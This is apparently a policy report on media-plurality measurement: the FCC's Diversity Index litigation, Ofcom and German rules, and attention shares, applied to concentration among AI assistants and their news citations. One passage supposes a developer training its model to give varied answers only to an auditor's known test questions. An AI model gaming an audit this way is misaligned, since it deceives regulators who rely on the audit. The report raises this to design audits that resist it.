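The Third Circuit majority objected to how the FCC had turned the HHI into a measure of diversity, and then into rules. It did not object to the HHI as a starting point, and it agreed that the FCC could drop the old ban on newspapers owning stations and keep some limits.

The court first objected to how the FCC had counted the internet. In the survey, 18.8% of respondents had named the internet as a source of local news, but Nielsen had not established which sites they meant. Other evidence before the court indicated that 62% of internet users got local news from newspaper websites and 39% from television stations' sites. A site that republishes a newspaper's stories adds no independent viewpoint, so the FCC should have discounted people who relied on such sites. It had discounted cable for much the same reason, and the court found no rational basis for treating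 the two differently. The FCC's examples of independent sites, the Drudge Report and Salon, covered national news.

This fault affected the scores more than the internet's 12.5% weight would suggest. The internet added the same 109 points in every market and made every other share smaller. If we remove it and scale the other weights up to 100%, the average five-station market rises from 911 to about 1,050, and the effect of a merger between a newspaper and a television station rises from 223 to about 290. The averages for markets with four, six and eight stations would also rise above the 1,000 line.

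The court's second objection was that the index gave every outlet within a medium an equal share. New York had 23 television stations, so each got 4.3% of television's weight, or about 1.5% of the whole market. A station owned by Dutchess Community College therefore counted for more than the New York Times Company, whose newspaper and radio station together got 1.4%. The court said that accepting this would require it "to abandon both logic and reality".

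The FCC had chosen the HHI to take account of the size of the merging companies, and equal shares also defeated that purpose. The FCC had used people's actual habits to weight television against newspapers, but refused to use them to weight one newspaper against another. It offered no evidence that stations often changed how much news they carried. On the constitutional problem, the court noted that Nielsen had asked people where they got their news, which did not require anyone to classify programmes.

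The rules also did not follow from the index scores. The table shows the average rise in the index after two kinds of merger in mid-sized markets.

| Television stations in the market | Newspaper, one television station and half the permitted radio stations (allowed) | Newspaper and two television stations (forbidden) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 393 | 376 |
| 6 | 340 | 357 |
| 7 | 247 | 242 |
| 8 | 314 | 308 |

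The allowed merger raised the score more than the forbidden one in three of the four market sizes. The court said that the FCC could choose where to draw a line, but could not put mergers on the wrong side of it without explanation. The gaps are at most 17 points, and averages from ten sampled markets could easily be off by that much. But if the two mergers' scores were too close to distinguish, the FCC needed another reason to allow one and forbid the other.

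Finally, the FCC did not show the public the index before using it. In its notice, the FCC had mentioned only that it was considering a "new metric" that might give different weights to different outlets. The court called this notice questionable and advised the FCC to invite comments on any new measure before adopting it. Comments would probably have helped, since anyone who checked the FCC's calculations for New York could have found the problem with the community college.

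### The dissent and the other critics

Chief Judge Anthony Scirica would have let the rules take effect. He argued that viewpoint diversity can never be measured as precisely as pollution, and that courts should not demand such precision from an agency. He thought the index was better than a count of outlets because the HHI formula is sensitive to differences in size. The FCC had been open about the index's limits and had used it only to support its own judgement. Congress required the FCC to review the rules regularly, so it could improve the survey next time.

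Much of Scirica's defence is persuasive. An agency that refuses to weight outlets is still weighting them, because a simple count treats them all as equal. But a rough measure is easier to defend as one piece of evidence among several than as the only one, and his defence depends on the FCC having had other grounds for its limits. The majority replied that the FCC had identified none. The limits generally followed the average changes in the index, but some contradicted them.

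Critics outside the court disagreed about what a better measure would look like. Mark Cooper, research director of the Consumer Federation of America, wanted more conventional economics. The federation's *Abracadabra! Hocus-Pocus! Making Media Market Power Disappear With the FCC's Diversity Index* (2003) called the index a "grotesque distortion" of the market analysis that economists routinely do. The federation had itself argued for such analysis and did not oppose measuring concentration, but it objected to an index that made dominant local companies look like small players in competitive markets.

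David Honig ran the Minority Media and Telecommunications Council, a civil rights group that was also challenging the rules in court. In *Why the FCC Avoids Broadcast Diversity Metrics* (2004), he argued that a diversity measure should show how much viewers and listeners benefit when diversity increases, and that the index did not. The council had offered the FCC two formulas. One estimated the point at which a radio market has too little revenue to support independent stations, and the other estimated what consumers gain from each additional source. According to Honig, the FCC mentioned neither. It also ignored advice from the council and sixteen other civil rights and religious organisations to test any index before relying on it.

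Honig also proposed relaxing the rules in stages. Every two years the FCC would measure diversity, competition and minority ownership, and it would relax the rules further only if the results were good. This would have dealt with Scirica's point that the effects of such rules are hard to predict, without basing the whole decision on the first version of the index.

### How the litigation ended

The Supreme Court declined to hear the media companies' appeals in 2005. Michael Powell, who chaired the FCC when it adopted the index, reportedly wondered after the ruling whether it was possible to draw lines at all, and whether the FCC should judge each merger separately. Goldfarb thought the index could be repaired more easily than Powell's doubts suggested. The FCC could treat cable and the internet alike and use real market shares, although companies would dispute the figures. The hard part would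 be making the limits on the number of outlets always agree with the index's scores.

In December 2007, the FCC adopted a rule that contained no index and went back to counting voices. In the twenty largest markets, the FCC would presume that a newspaper could own one television or radio station, as long as the television station was not among the top four and at least eight independent "major media voices" remained. In other markets, it would generally presume that a newspaper could not. It would then weigh the facts of each case, including the finances of the newspaper or station.

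The Third Circuit struck down that rule in 2011, this time because the FCC had not given the public proper notice. In 2017 the FCC repealed its cross-ownership limits, and in 2019 the Third Circuit overturned the repeal because the FCC had not adequately analyzed its effect on ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that judgment in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). It held that the FCC had made a reasonable prediction from limited data and was not legally required to conduct its own studies. The Court did not consider the Diversity Index, so there was still no approved way to measure viewpoints after seventeen years of litigation.

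### What counts as one voice among assistants

The FCC could start from a directory of stations and newspapers, most of which had a single owner who controlled what they carried. With AI assistants, one company may train the model and another run the assistant, and both can influence the same answer. Microsoft, for example, launched its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models. A developer may also offer several versions of a model at once.

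Suppose five assistants share a market. Company P's assistant runs on a model P trained and has 50% of use. Companies Q and R also run assistants on P's model, with 20% and 5% of use respectively. Company S trained two models and runs one assistant on each, with 15% and 10% of use.

| What counts as one voice | Number of voices | HHI with equal weights | HHI weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each assistant | 5 | 2,000 | 3,250 |
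| Each company that runs an assistant | 4 | 2,500 | 3,550 |
| Each model | 3 | 3,333 | 5,950 |
| Each company that trained a model | 2 | 5,000 | 6,250 |

The same market can score anything from 2,000 to 6,250, and the right figure depends on why we are counting. In the stadium example, the danger was that somebody would keep a view from the public, so a voice was anyone with the power to do that. With assistants, more than one company can have this power over the same answer. P can affect 75% of use through the way it trains its model. Q, R and S can affect their own shares of 20%, 5% and 25% through their instructions. These figures add up to 125% because P shares its power over some answers with Q and R.

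The HHI needs shares that add up to 100%, so it can't describe this market in one score. Two scores would be better, one for the companies that train models and another for those that run assistants. A high first score and a low second one would mean that many companies depend on a few developers, which an average would hide.

The assistants from Q and R resemble the websites that republished newspapers. They give people more places to ask, but the answers come from a model that P trained. However, a newspaper's website usually carries the same articles as the paper, whereas Q can change its assistant's answers with different instructions, extra training or a different search engine. Putting the same questions to both assistants many times would test whether Q adds a voice. The Third Circuit expected the FCC to have evidence of independent local news sites before it counted the internet.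 By the same standard, assistants on one model should count as one voice until somebody shows that they differ in viewpoint and not just in wording.

Model versions raise the opposite problem, because one speaker can be counted as several. In Anytown, the FCC counted two ways of connecting to the same websites as two internet voices. As one voice, the internet's 12.5% share would have added 156 points to the score, but split into 10.2% and 2.3%, it added only 109. The lower score made the market look more diverse, although nobody had anything new to read. An auditor who lists a developer's large model, small model and last year's model as three voices will lower the score in the same way. If the versions give different viewpoints, the auditor can record that as variety within one developer's products.

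Model updates are another reason to count developers rather than versions. The FCC lacked evidence that stations often changed their content, but developers do replace and update their models. One update can change the answers of every assistant that uses the model, including those that other companies run. Three versions that give different views today could all give the same view after their developer's next release.

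The court's remarks about the internet leave open whether an assistant counts as a voice. The court said that media outlets bring news together and judge what is important, which is why a city's website didn't qualify. Assistants do both, but the court also said that the Drudge Report, which collected stories from other sites, was not normally a source of news. These remarks are compatible if we keep two separate counts. An assistant that summarises other people's reporting affects which views its users see, so it belongs in a count of outlets that can leave a view out, but not in a count of outlets that do their own reporting.

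### Weights, limits and tests for assistants

If a regulator added assistants to an existing press index as one more medium and gave each an equal share, it would repeat the FCC's mistake with the community college by ignoring which assistants people use. Suppose a survey of how much people use assistants gives them a weight of 10%, and there are twenty of them. With equal shares, each gets 0.5% of the market and adds 0.25 points to the score. If one of them has 70% of all assistant use, its share should be 7%, and it should add 49 points.

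Equal weighting also makes the index easy to manipulate. Three equally weighted models have an HHI of 3,333. If developers release seven more that nobody uses, the HHI falls to 1,000, though users notice no difference. Television stations needed a licence and a frequency, which limited how far anyone could inflate the count. But developers of open-weight models let others download and modify them, so anybody can publish a slightly altered copy.

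The FCC mainly defended its index as useful in the aggregate, but that defence doesn't work for an index of AI assistants. The FCC could average over many local markets, so an odd result for one newspaper made little difference. The leading assistants each serve whole countries, so a regulator has one national market with a handful of assistants, and no other markets to average out the error if it misclassifies one. In the five-assistant market, treating P's and Q's assistants as separate models would give a usage-weighted HHI of 3,750 instead of 5,950.

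That difference also matters for limits. Suppose instead that Q starts with its own model, and P's model serves only P and R. Q then drops its model and licenses P's. The HHI of models rises from 3,750 to 5,950, as it would if P's developer had taken over Q's developer and shut down Q's model. But a merger rule would not apply to the licence, because nobody has bought anything. A regulator that uses such an index to limit takeovers has to explain why it permits licences that raise the score just as much. Q's power to change its instructions or move to another model may be a good explanation, but the FCC lost partly because it gave no such explanation.

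Honig's demand for testing is easier to meet with assistants than with stations. Before relying on an index, a regulator could try it on cases with an obvious right answer. For example, two assistants that give identical answers should not score as more diverse than one, a model without users should not affect a measure of what people receive, and renaming an old version of a model should not change the score. If an index fails such tests, survey data will not correct the fault.

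Publishing the index for comment is also desirable, but it creates a risk that the FCC did not face. A developer that knows the exact test questions can train its model to give varied answers to only those questions, whereas a newspaper could not easily change its circulation to please a regulator. A regulator could publish its definition of a voice, its weights, its calculations and some sample questions, and withhold the other questions until the audit is over.

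## Measuring the share of public attention

The FCC gave every newspaper in a town the same share because it declined to measure how many people read each one. British and German regulators start from audience size, so a paper with few readers gets a small share. They then have to decide how to compare readers with viewers, and which company to credit with the audience when one distributes another's news.

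### Ofcom's framework

Ofcom's *Measurement framework for media plurality* (2015) sorts the evidence about a news market into four categories. The last column of the table shows how each category might apply to AI assistants.

| Category | Evidence | For assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Number of news providers | Number of assistants open to the public |
| Consumption | How many people use each source, how often, and how many sources each person uses | The same, for each assistant |
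| Impact | How important a source is to its users, whether they trust it, and whether it helps them make up their minds | The same, for each assistant |
| Context | Governance, funding, owners' control over editors, variety within an outlet, regulation | Providers' instructions to the model, variety within its answers, regulation |

The framework covers only news and current affairs. Someone who asks an assistant whether congestion charges work might not think of the answer as news, but it could affect their opinion about the high street more than a news bulletin would.

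Ofcom does not combine the categories into a score. It had proposed calculating the HHI from shares of consumption, but dropped the idea after the BBC pointed to doubts Ofcom itself had expressed about using the HHI across different media. It now inspects the shares directly, which it considers "less mechanistic". Without a score, Ofcom can't permit a merger that scores worse than one it opposes, as the FCC did. But a company planning a merger can't work out in advance what Ofcom will conclude, and critics will find it harder to show that the conclusion was wrong.

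The main measure of consumption across all media is the share of references. Interviewers ask people which news sources they use and how often. Ofcom weights each mention of a source by its frequency, adds up the mentions, and divides by the total for all sources. If person i uses source m fᵢₘ times a week, then

share of references of m = Σᵢ fᵢₘ / Σᵢ Σₖ fᵢₖ

Suppose three residents report the following weekly use.

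| | BBC | Local paper | Assistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 7 | 7 | 1 | 15 |
| Second resident | 1 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Third resident | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 8 | 7 | 11 | 26 |
| Share of references | 30.8% | 26.9% | 42.3% | 100% |

The measure treats every use alike, so a glance at a headline counts as much as an hour with a newspaper.

In 2020 Ofcom used share of references to advise on a newspaper merger. Daily Mail and General Trust (DMGT), which owns the Daily Mail, had bought the company that published the i, a smaller national daily. The purchase raised DMGT's share from 3.57% to 3.63%. Ofcom concluded that this small rise did not indicate a meaningful loss of plurality. It also expected the i to remain a distinct voice within the group, and took into account that print sales were falling and digital revenue was not making up the difference. It saw no need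 for a fuller investigation on plurality grounds.

### The sale of the Telegraph

DMGT next bid for the Telegraph, a conservative broadsheet that had lacked a permanent owner since 2023. This time the government looked at shares of newspaper circulation. In a letter about the bid, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (2026) gave the figures below. The last column shows the merger's effect on the HHI, calculated with the 2ab formula.

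| Market | DMGT | Telegraph titles | Together | Rise in HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National daily papers in print | 50.62% | 5.52% | 56.14% | 559 |
| National Sunday papers in print | 27.30% | 6.00% | 33.30% | 328 |
| Right-leaning national dailies in print | 35.71% | 10.97% | 46.68% | 783 |

DMGT had half of the market for daily papers, but a few years earlier it had under 4% of references across all media. The years and units differ, but most of the gap arises because the second figure covers all media. Television, radio and websites make up most of people's reported news use, so even a dominant newspaper group has a small share of the total.

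The third row required the department to sort newspapers by their politics, a judgement that the FCC had refused to make. The department argued that the Mail and the Telegraph often agree but remain distinctive voices with different audiences, and that a single owner could merge their editorial positions. Readers on the right would then lose a choice, though the figures for the whole market would barely change. The same problem could arise with assistants. If the only two that argue for some group's position merged, the merger might matter more to that group than their combined share of use suggests.

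On 12 February 2026 the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, asked Ofcom to report on whether DMGT's bid for the Telegraph would leave a sufficient plurality of views and of owners. In March, before Ofcom had reported, the seller turned to Axel Springer, the German publisher of Bild and Politico, partly because of the slow regulatory process, according to Press Gazette. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Proposed sale of the Telegraph to Axel Springer update* (2026) announced on 14 April that Nandy consented to the sale and did not currently intend to intervene in the merger.

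Ofcom delivered its report on DMGT's bid a week later and left publication to the minister (Ofcom, *Public interest test on the potential merger situation*, 2023, updated page). Axel Springer completed its £575 million purchase of the Telegraph on 30 June (Tobitt, *Axel Springer promises 'AI-powered transformation' as it completes Telegraph deal*, 2026). The case therefore ended without a ruling on how much of the press DMGT may own.

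Axel Springer owned none of the other national newspapers on the department's list, so the sale left the number of owners and their shares unchanged. A new owner can still change what a newspaper argues for, and measures of share would not detect the change. They have the same limitation when applied to AI assistants, since a provider can replace the underlying model without losing any users.

In a larger case now under way, Sky wants to buy ITV's media and entertainment business. Ofcom has until 27 January 2027 to report on the deal's effect on plurality, according to the CMA's *Sky / ITV merger inquiry* (2026). Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026) found that ITV reaches 50% of adults with news and Sky about a third. Adding these figures would double-count people who use both, so the combined reach could be anything from 50%, if every Sky user also uses ITV, to about 83%, if none does.

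### Germany's 30% rule

Ofcom has declined to set a limit on a company's share of news. It argued in 2015 that an absolute limit leaves no room for context, such as whether a struggling newspaper can survive without a buyer. Germany has had a limit since 1997. If a company's television channels average 30% of viewing over a year, German law presumes it has dominant power over opinion. The threshold falls to 25% if the company is also dominant in a related media market, or if its television and other media together have as much influence as a broadcaster with 30%. The shares cover all viewing, so films and football count as much as news.

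The second route to 25% requires a rate for converting other media into television viewing, and Axel Springer's attempt to buy the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1 showed how much the choice of rate matters. The broadcaster had about 22% of viewing, and Springer had about 26% of daily newspaper circulation. Germany's media concentration commission (KEK) judged that a newspaper has two-thirds of television's influence, because television combines moving pictures with speed and a wide reach. Springer's newspapers therefore counted as about 17% of viewing. This brought the total to 39% before KEK had considered magazines and websites, and KEK blocked the deal in January 2006.

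The total is not a share of anything, since a company that owned all of Germany's television and all its daily newspapers would have 167%. KEK could reply that the law required it to decide only whether the merged company would be as influential as a broadcaster with 30%, and that the figures need not add up to 100% for that. But the answer then depends entirely on how much influence newspapers are assumed to have relative to television. With these figures, the total passes 30% if that ratio is above about 0.31. KEK used two-thirds, so it could have been wrong by a wide margin and still reached the same result. No experiment had established either number, though.

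Springer gave up the bid, which the competition authority also opposed, but continued to challenge KEK's decision in court. In 2014 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the refusal was unlawful. ProSiebenSat.1's own audience was below even the lower threshold.

A regulator who added assistants to this model would need another conversion rate, between conversations and television viewing. The model also starts from television, so a company without a television channel can't reach the threshold, however many people use its assistant.

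### Prat's attention share

The economist Andrea Prat avoids converting one medium into another by starting from the person who receives the news. Each person has one unit of attention and divides it among the sources they use. If aᵢₘ is the fraction that person i gives to source m, the source's attention share among N people is

αₘ = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢₘ

Ofcom proposed adding attention share to its own measure, share of references, and calculated both from the same survey answers. In its example, one person uses the BBC and ITV once a week each, and another uses only ITV, once a week. ITV has two of the three references, or 67%. But it has half of the first person's attention and all of the second's, so its attention share is the average of the two, 75%.

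The difference is wider for the three residents above. The assistant receives 1/15 of the first resident's attention, 7/8 of the second's and all of the third's. Its attention share is the average of these, 64.7%, compared with 42.3% of references. The third resident uses the assistant only three times a week, but uses no other source. If people who rely on one assistant follow little other news, counting references will understate how much it could influence them.

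In *Media Power* (2018), Prat connected attention to a specific harm, that an owner could make voters elect the wrong candidate. The simplest case assumes that all voters divide their attention in the same way, believe whatever they hear, and choose the candidate whom most reports favour. Suppose an owner with attention share α always favours candidate A, while a fraction s of all other reports favours B. Voters then hear B favoured in (1 − α)s of reports, and B wins only if this is more than half. The owner can therefore overturn a lead for B among honest reports, 2s − 1, of up to

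π = α / (1 − α)

An owner with a fifth of attention has a π of 0.25 and can defeat a candidate whom honest reports favour by 62.5% to 37.5%. An owner with half or more can decide any election. Power also grows faster than attention. If two owners with 20% each merge, the new company has a π of 0.67, more than their combined 0.5. The index therefore gives a reason to worry about mergers that the HHI does not give when applied to opinions. In Prat's American estimates, companies that reached people mainly through television ranked highest.

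The index is an upper bound, because real voters discount what a partisan source tells them. Readers of the Daily Mail know roughly where it stands. Users of an assistant that favours one side may not know that it does, so Prat's assumption of trusting voters could be more accurate for them. But an assistant has this power only if somebody steers its answers towards one candidate, or if its errors happen to favour the same side. A high attention share doesn't show that either is happening.

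### What people remember, and for how long they read

Both shares depend on people's memories, which are least reliable for online news. Ofcom compared survey answers with automatic browsing records and found that more people visited news websites than said they did. Ofcom tells critics that no other source covers every medium, because the industry's figures for television, radio and websites use methods that cannot be reconciled. It therefore keeps the survey and checks it against those figures one medium at a time.

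Browsing records also have gaps. They show that someone opened Facebook, but not whether they read news there or looked at a friend's photos. If several tabs were open, the records may not show whether a search engine led the person to a news site. Software that records everything on the screen would solve this, but Ofcom found it too expensive to use routinely. The gap would be just as large for assistants, since a record of a twenty-minute visit to ChatGPT doesn't show whether the user asked about an election or a recipe.

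Critics also object that the survey measures how often people use a source rather than for how long. Ofcom answered that people can't accurately estimate the time they spend with each source, but it has since published time estimates for broad categories. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that British adults spend 72 minutes a day with news, including 26 minutes through search engines, social media, AI and other intermediaries and eight on publishers' own websites. Time is also an imperfect measure of influence. An assistant may condense four articles into a paragraph that takes thirty seconds to read, and the reader may remember more of it than of the articles.

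Small changes in a survey can also change its results. In 2025 Ofcom began asking people what news they had come across in the past month, instead of what they used "nowadays", and encouraged them to include news they had encountered by accident. Reported use rose on every platform. Ofcom therefore warns against comparing the figures directly with those of earlier years. The change in questions also makes it harder to measure how far assistants have displaced older sources.

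The last criticism is that Ofcom leaves it to judgement how much plurality is sufficient. Ofcom replied that further guidance was for Parliament to consider. Germany's experience partly supports Ofcom, because setting a fixed threshold of 30% did not prevent eight years of argument about what to count towards it, although a company can at least tell when it is near the threshold.

### Who gets the credit for an article

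If somebody reads a BBC article in Apple News, an app that collects stories from many publishers, the use could count for the BBC, Apple or both. In 2015 Ofcom said it would count such intermediaries separately from news producers. By 2022 it had acknowledged that its survey mixed the two, and that each respondent in effect decided who got the credit.

Suppose people read ten articles: four on the BBC's website, two from the BBC in Apple News and four on ITV's website.

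| Who gets the credit | BBC | Apple News | ITV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The producer | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| The service where people read it | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Both | 50% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Crediting only Apple's service understates the BBC's audience, and crediting only the producer hides Apple's influence over which articles people see. Crediting both inflates the total, which lowers ITV's share by almost seven points even though nobody has stopped reading it. Respondents don't all follow the same rule, so the published share mixes all three methods in unknown proportions.

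According to Ofcom's 2026 figures, BBC News reaches 77% of adults through its own services and 80% when social media and video platforms are included. Among people aged 16 to 24, including these platforms raises the figure from 66% to 73%. The effect on shares of references could be larger, because someone who watches the BBC on television and also sees its clips on YouTube every day adds many references but doesn't increase the BBC's reach.

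Ofcom invited comments on several possible changes to the survey, including two separate sets of questions. One would ask whose journalism people read, wherever they find it, and the other would ask which services they use to reach it. A BBC story read on Apple News would count towards the BBC in the first set and Apple in the second. The first set is hard to answer. Ofcom cited research by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, which found that fewer than half of online users remember the brand behind a story they reached through search or social media.

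### Why assistants make attribution harder

A BBC article in Apple News keeps the BBC's name, wording and choice of what to put first. An assistant instead writes a new text from several articles and may add material that the model learned in training. If the answer doesn't show whose journalism it draws on, users can't answer Ofcom's first set of questions. They can still answer the second set, because they know which assistant they used.

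Even someone who has an answer's full text and citations must choose how to divide credit among outlets. Suppose an answer about the high street has ten sentences. Four rely on the BBC, two on the first local paper, and two on facts that both local papers reported, and the other two have no identifiable source. Dividing credit equally among the three cited outlets gives the second paper 33%. Dividing it by sentence, and splitting the shared sentences equally, gives the second paper 10%, the first paper 30% and the BBC 40%, and leaves 20% unassigned.

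An auditor might instead remove one article at a time and ask the assistant to write the answer again. If the answer changes, the missing article mattered. This would identify an exclusive report, but it fails for facts that both papers published. Removing either paper's article changes nothing, so neither paper gets credit, although the assistant would lack those facts if both articles were removed. The auditor would also have to repeat each test many times, because answers vary by chance.

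A more basic difficulty is that an assistant can use a source's facts without conveying its viewpoint. For example, it could take all its facts from a newspaper that campaigns for closing the high street, and then recommend keeping the street open. Crediting the newspaper with that reader's attention would be fair if we wanted to know whose reporting people depend on, but wrong if we wanted to know which views they heard, because the reader never saw the newspaper's argument.

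An AI assistant that rewrites the news both distributes publishers' content and produces its own, so Ofcom's existing categories don't settle who produced its answer. In 2015, Ofcom considered commercial radio stations whose bulletins came from Sky News Radio. RadioCentre, the industry body, objected that crediting Sky ignored the stations' own editorial role. Ofcom decided that a station counts as a producer if it uses another company's material and also produces its own. By that rule, an assistant that adds its own explanation to newspapers' facts would be a producer, although it employs no reporters. Yet the 2026 report classes AI tools as online intermediaries, which it defines as services that distribute publishers' content and do not produce their own.

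The popularity of news outlets is also a poor guide to the sources of an assistant's answers. The BBC is Britain's most used news provider, but IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* found it entirely missing from ChatGPT's answers to news queries. Publishers' own records don't reveal the sources either, because they leave out people who read a chatbot's answer without visiting the publisher's site. The Decoder reports that only 4% of people who get news from chatbots regularly click through to the original sources.

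### How many people use assistants for news

Ofcom's 2026 report is the first to include a question on whether British adults had used AI for news in the past month. Of 5,397 respondents, 21% said they had, rising to 37% of those aged 25 to 34. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) puts general use of AI tools much higher, at 54% of adults. The proportion who use them on questions that bear on public opinion probably lies between 21% and 54%.

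The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its *Digital News Report*. The proportion who used AI chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, although it did not change in Britain or the United States (Tobitt, 2026). Only 1% called AI their main source of news (MediaPost, 2026). For most users, then, an assistant is one source among several, so its reach overstates its share of attention.

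Figures for individual assistants are scarcer. Ponsford reports that 13% of British adults had used ChatGPT for news in the past month, more than any other AI app. That is 62% of those who had used any AI for news, but this figure measures reach, not share of use. The table shows two patterns consistent with the survey, assuming that ChatGPT has a single rival and that everyone uses each of their assistants equally often.

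| Pattern | ChatGPT's share of references | ChatGPT's share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses both assistants | 62% | 62% |
| All ChatGPT users also use the rival | 38% | 31% |

In the second pattern, the 13% who use ChatGPT and the 21% who use the rival produce 34 references, 13 of them to ChatGPT. ChatGPT also gets only half of its own users' attention. It could therefore dominate the news that people get from assistants or be a clear second. Ofcom would need to publish how often people use each assistant, and which ones they use together, for readers to know which is true.

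Impact is also hard to judge. Ofcom found that people rate news on AI services below news from traditional media for trust, accuracy and impartiality, but above news on social media. But according to The Decoder, 44% of people who actively use chatbots for news trust that news. Non-users' opinions are weak evidence of an assistant's influence on its users, so the answers to Ofcom's impact questions should be reported separately for users.

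### The data an index would need

Surveys can show roughly how many people use each assistant, but an index needs better figures because usage weights can change its score considerably.

 Most of these are in the companies' own records.

1. *Answers and users.* Each company would report how many people used its assistant in a given country and how many answers they received. All would have to use the same period, because monthly users of one product can't be compared with weekly users of another.
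2. *Subject.* The company would report how many answers concerned news or public questions. The regulator would have to define these categories, or each company could choose the definition that made it look smallest.
3. *Concentration of use.* A total of a million answers could come from a million people or from a few thousand heavy users. A count of light, medium and heavy users would distinguish the two without identifying anyone.
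4. *Model and sources.* For a sample of answers, the company would record which model wrote the text, which pages the assistant retrieved and which it cited. Retrieved pages matter because an assistant may use an article without naming it.
5. *Other companies' products.* Developers also supply models to search engines, apps and other assistants. They would report this use separately, so that the regulator could credit it to the developer, to the company that runs the product, or to each in a separate count.

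These records would be enough to calculate shares of references among assistants, but not Prat's attention shares. Attention shares depend on which other sources each person uses, and each company sees only what people do in its own product. OpenAI can't tell, for example, whether somebody who asks ChatGPT about the council also reads two newspapers.

A regulator would therefore also need a panel of volunteers who let it record their use of all news sources. Ofcom already has access to browsing data from a panel of about 10,000 people, and researchers have used a browser extension to record the news in people's Facebook feeds. A similar extension could save the text of assistants' answers, but it would miss phone apps and spoken conversations. Since 21% of adults use AI for news, a representative panel of 10,000 would include about 2,100 such users. That is enough to estimate the shares of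 the leading assistants, but perhaps not to study a small one that is popular with a particular political group.

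## Which publishers assistants cite

The companies that run assistants hold most of the data on who uses them, but anyone can ask an assistant about the news and record the outlets it cites. A regulator can then group those outlets by owner and calculate an HHI from their shares of citations, as it would for newspapers. Dragomir counts source attribution among the few features of assistants that regulators can observe without new disclosure laws.

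### How a page becomes a citation

An assistant with web search usually produces a cited answer in five steps.

1. The model decides whether to search, and writes one or more queries.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages.
3. Software copies passages from some of those pages into the text that the model reads.
4. The model writes an answer and marks which pages its statements come from.
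5. The interface shows some or all of those pages as links.

A publisher may go uncited because its page ranks too low, because it has blocked the company's crawler (the program that collects pages), or because the model uses the page without crediting it. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) reports that Strauss and colleagues examined about 14,000 conversations and found a substantial gap between the pages that models appeared to visit and the pages they cited. Citations also omit what the model learned in training.

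### How concentrated the citations are

In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) compared three models with Google News. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and American tariffs. Google News returned an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic. Gemini returned 15.2, Claude 13.1 and GPT-4o-Mini 11.1, although the gap between Gemini and Google News could be due to chance. Only GPT-4o-Mini spread its citations significantly less evenly than Google News, as measured by the Gini coefficient.

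Minici and colleagues suggest that users of these models may see fewer viewpoints, because each outlet typically has its own editorial perspective. They assumed this without testing it. They asked for a list of ten links, which tests how a model searches more than how it writes an answer. They also reached the models through an API, the connection companies provide for other software, which may give different results from the product people use. The Decoder reports that researchers in Hamburg compared the two for ChatGPT, using more than 24,000 answers to news questions in German-speaking countries. The API relied more on encyclopaedias and niche sites than the product did, unless the researchers asked for a broad mix of sources.

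The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map*, first announced as the AI Pluralism Monitor, records full answers from the free versions of ten assistants. It has published results for Romania, Spain and Hungary, the first three of ten planned countries. For Hungary, the researchers asked each assistant 20 questions in English and Hungarian, using thousands of wordings. They archived about 320,000 answers, but the published source shares come from a much smaller sample of 400 runs, in which the assistants used a source 4,435 times.

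The Center concluded that "nothing here is concentrated" in its Hungarian results. The websites of the European Union's institutions, which the researchers counted as one source, received the largest share of citations, 4.7%. The top three sources together received 11.1%. In Romania, the European Commission came first with 4%, and the top three again received about 11%.

These figures are low partly because they pool ten assistants, two languages, and subjects from elections to festivals. In ChatGPT's answers about Hungary, EU institutions had 16.2% of citations and Reuters 14.5%. The pool also gives more weight to assistants that cite more. The French assistant Mistral Vibe supplied about 17% of the citations and ChatGPT about 12%, although far more people use ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had 70% of use and the other nine assistants kept their present proportions, the EU institutions' share would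 be about 12% instead of 4.7%.

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, studied answers to users' own questions on Search Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI search models. Between March and May 2025, twelve models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave about 65,000 answers there, with 366,087 citations. Only 9% of the citations were to news outlets, and the table covers only those. Yang did not calculate the HHI, but the published shares of the top twenty outlets limit it to the values in the last row, because no other outlet can have a larger share than the twentieth.

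| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different news outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share of the top twenty | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| HHI (estimated) | about 800 | 70 to 125 | 50 to 105 |

Perplexity's citations are more concentrated than Google's by the Gini coefficient but less concentrated by the share going to the top twenty outlets. Yang attributes this to Perplexity citing many outlets only once or twice, which adds variety but also makes the distribution more unequal, raising the Gini coefficient. These outlets have little effect on the HHI, which is more sensitive to large shares, such as the 22.8% of OpenAI's models' news citations that went to Reuters. The HHI for OpenAI's models, 800, is still below 1,000, the FCC's upper limit for an unconcentrated market.

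Narrower questions give higher concentration scores. For *Revealed* (2026), the British think tank IPPR put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that on average 34% of a tool's news citations went to a single brand. That share alone adds at least 1,156 points to the average tool's HHI, more than OpenAI's entire score in Yang's data. A regulator could therefore make the same assistant look diverse or concentrated by changing how broad the questions are.

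Readership is concentrated too, so we need to check whether citations are more concentrated than the visits publishers already get. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares the two across dozens of countries, using citation data from Ahrefs, a marketing data company that records assistants' answers to common search questions. The table shows the HHI of citations divided by the HHI of web traffic in the median country.

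| Assistant | By outlet | By owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
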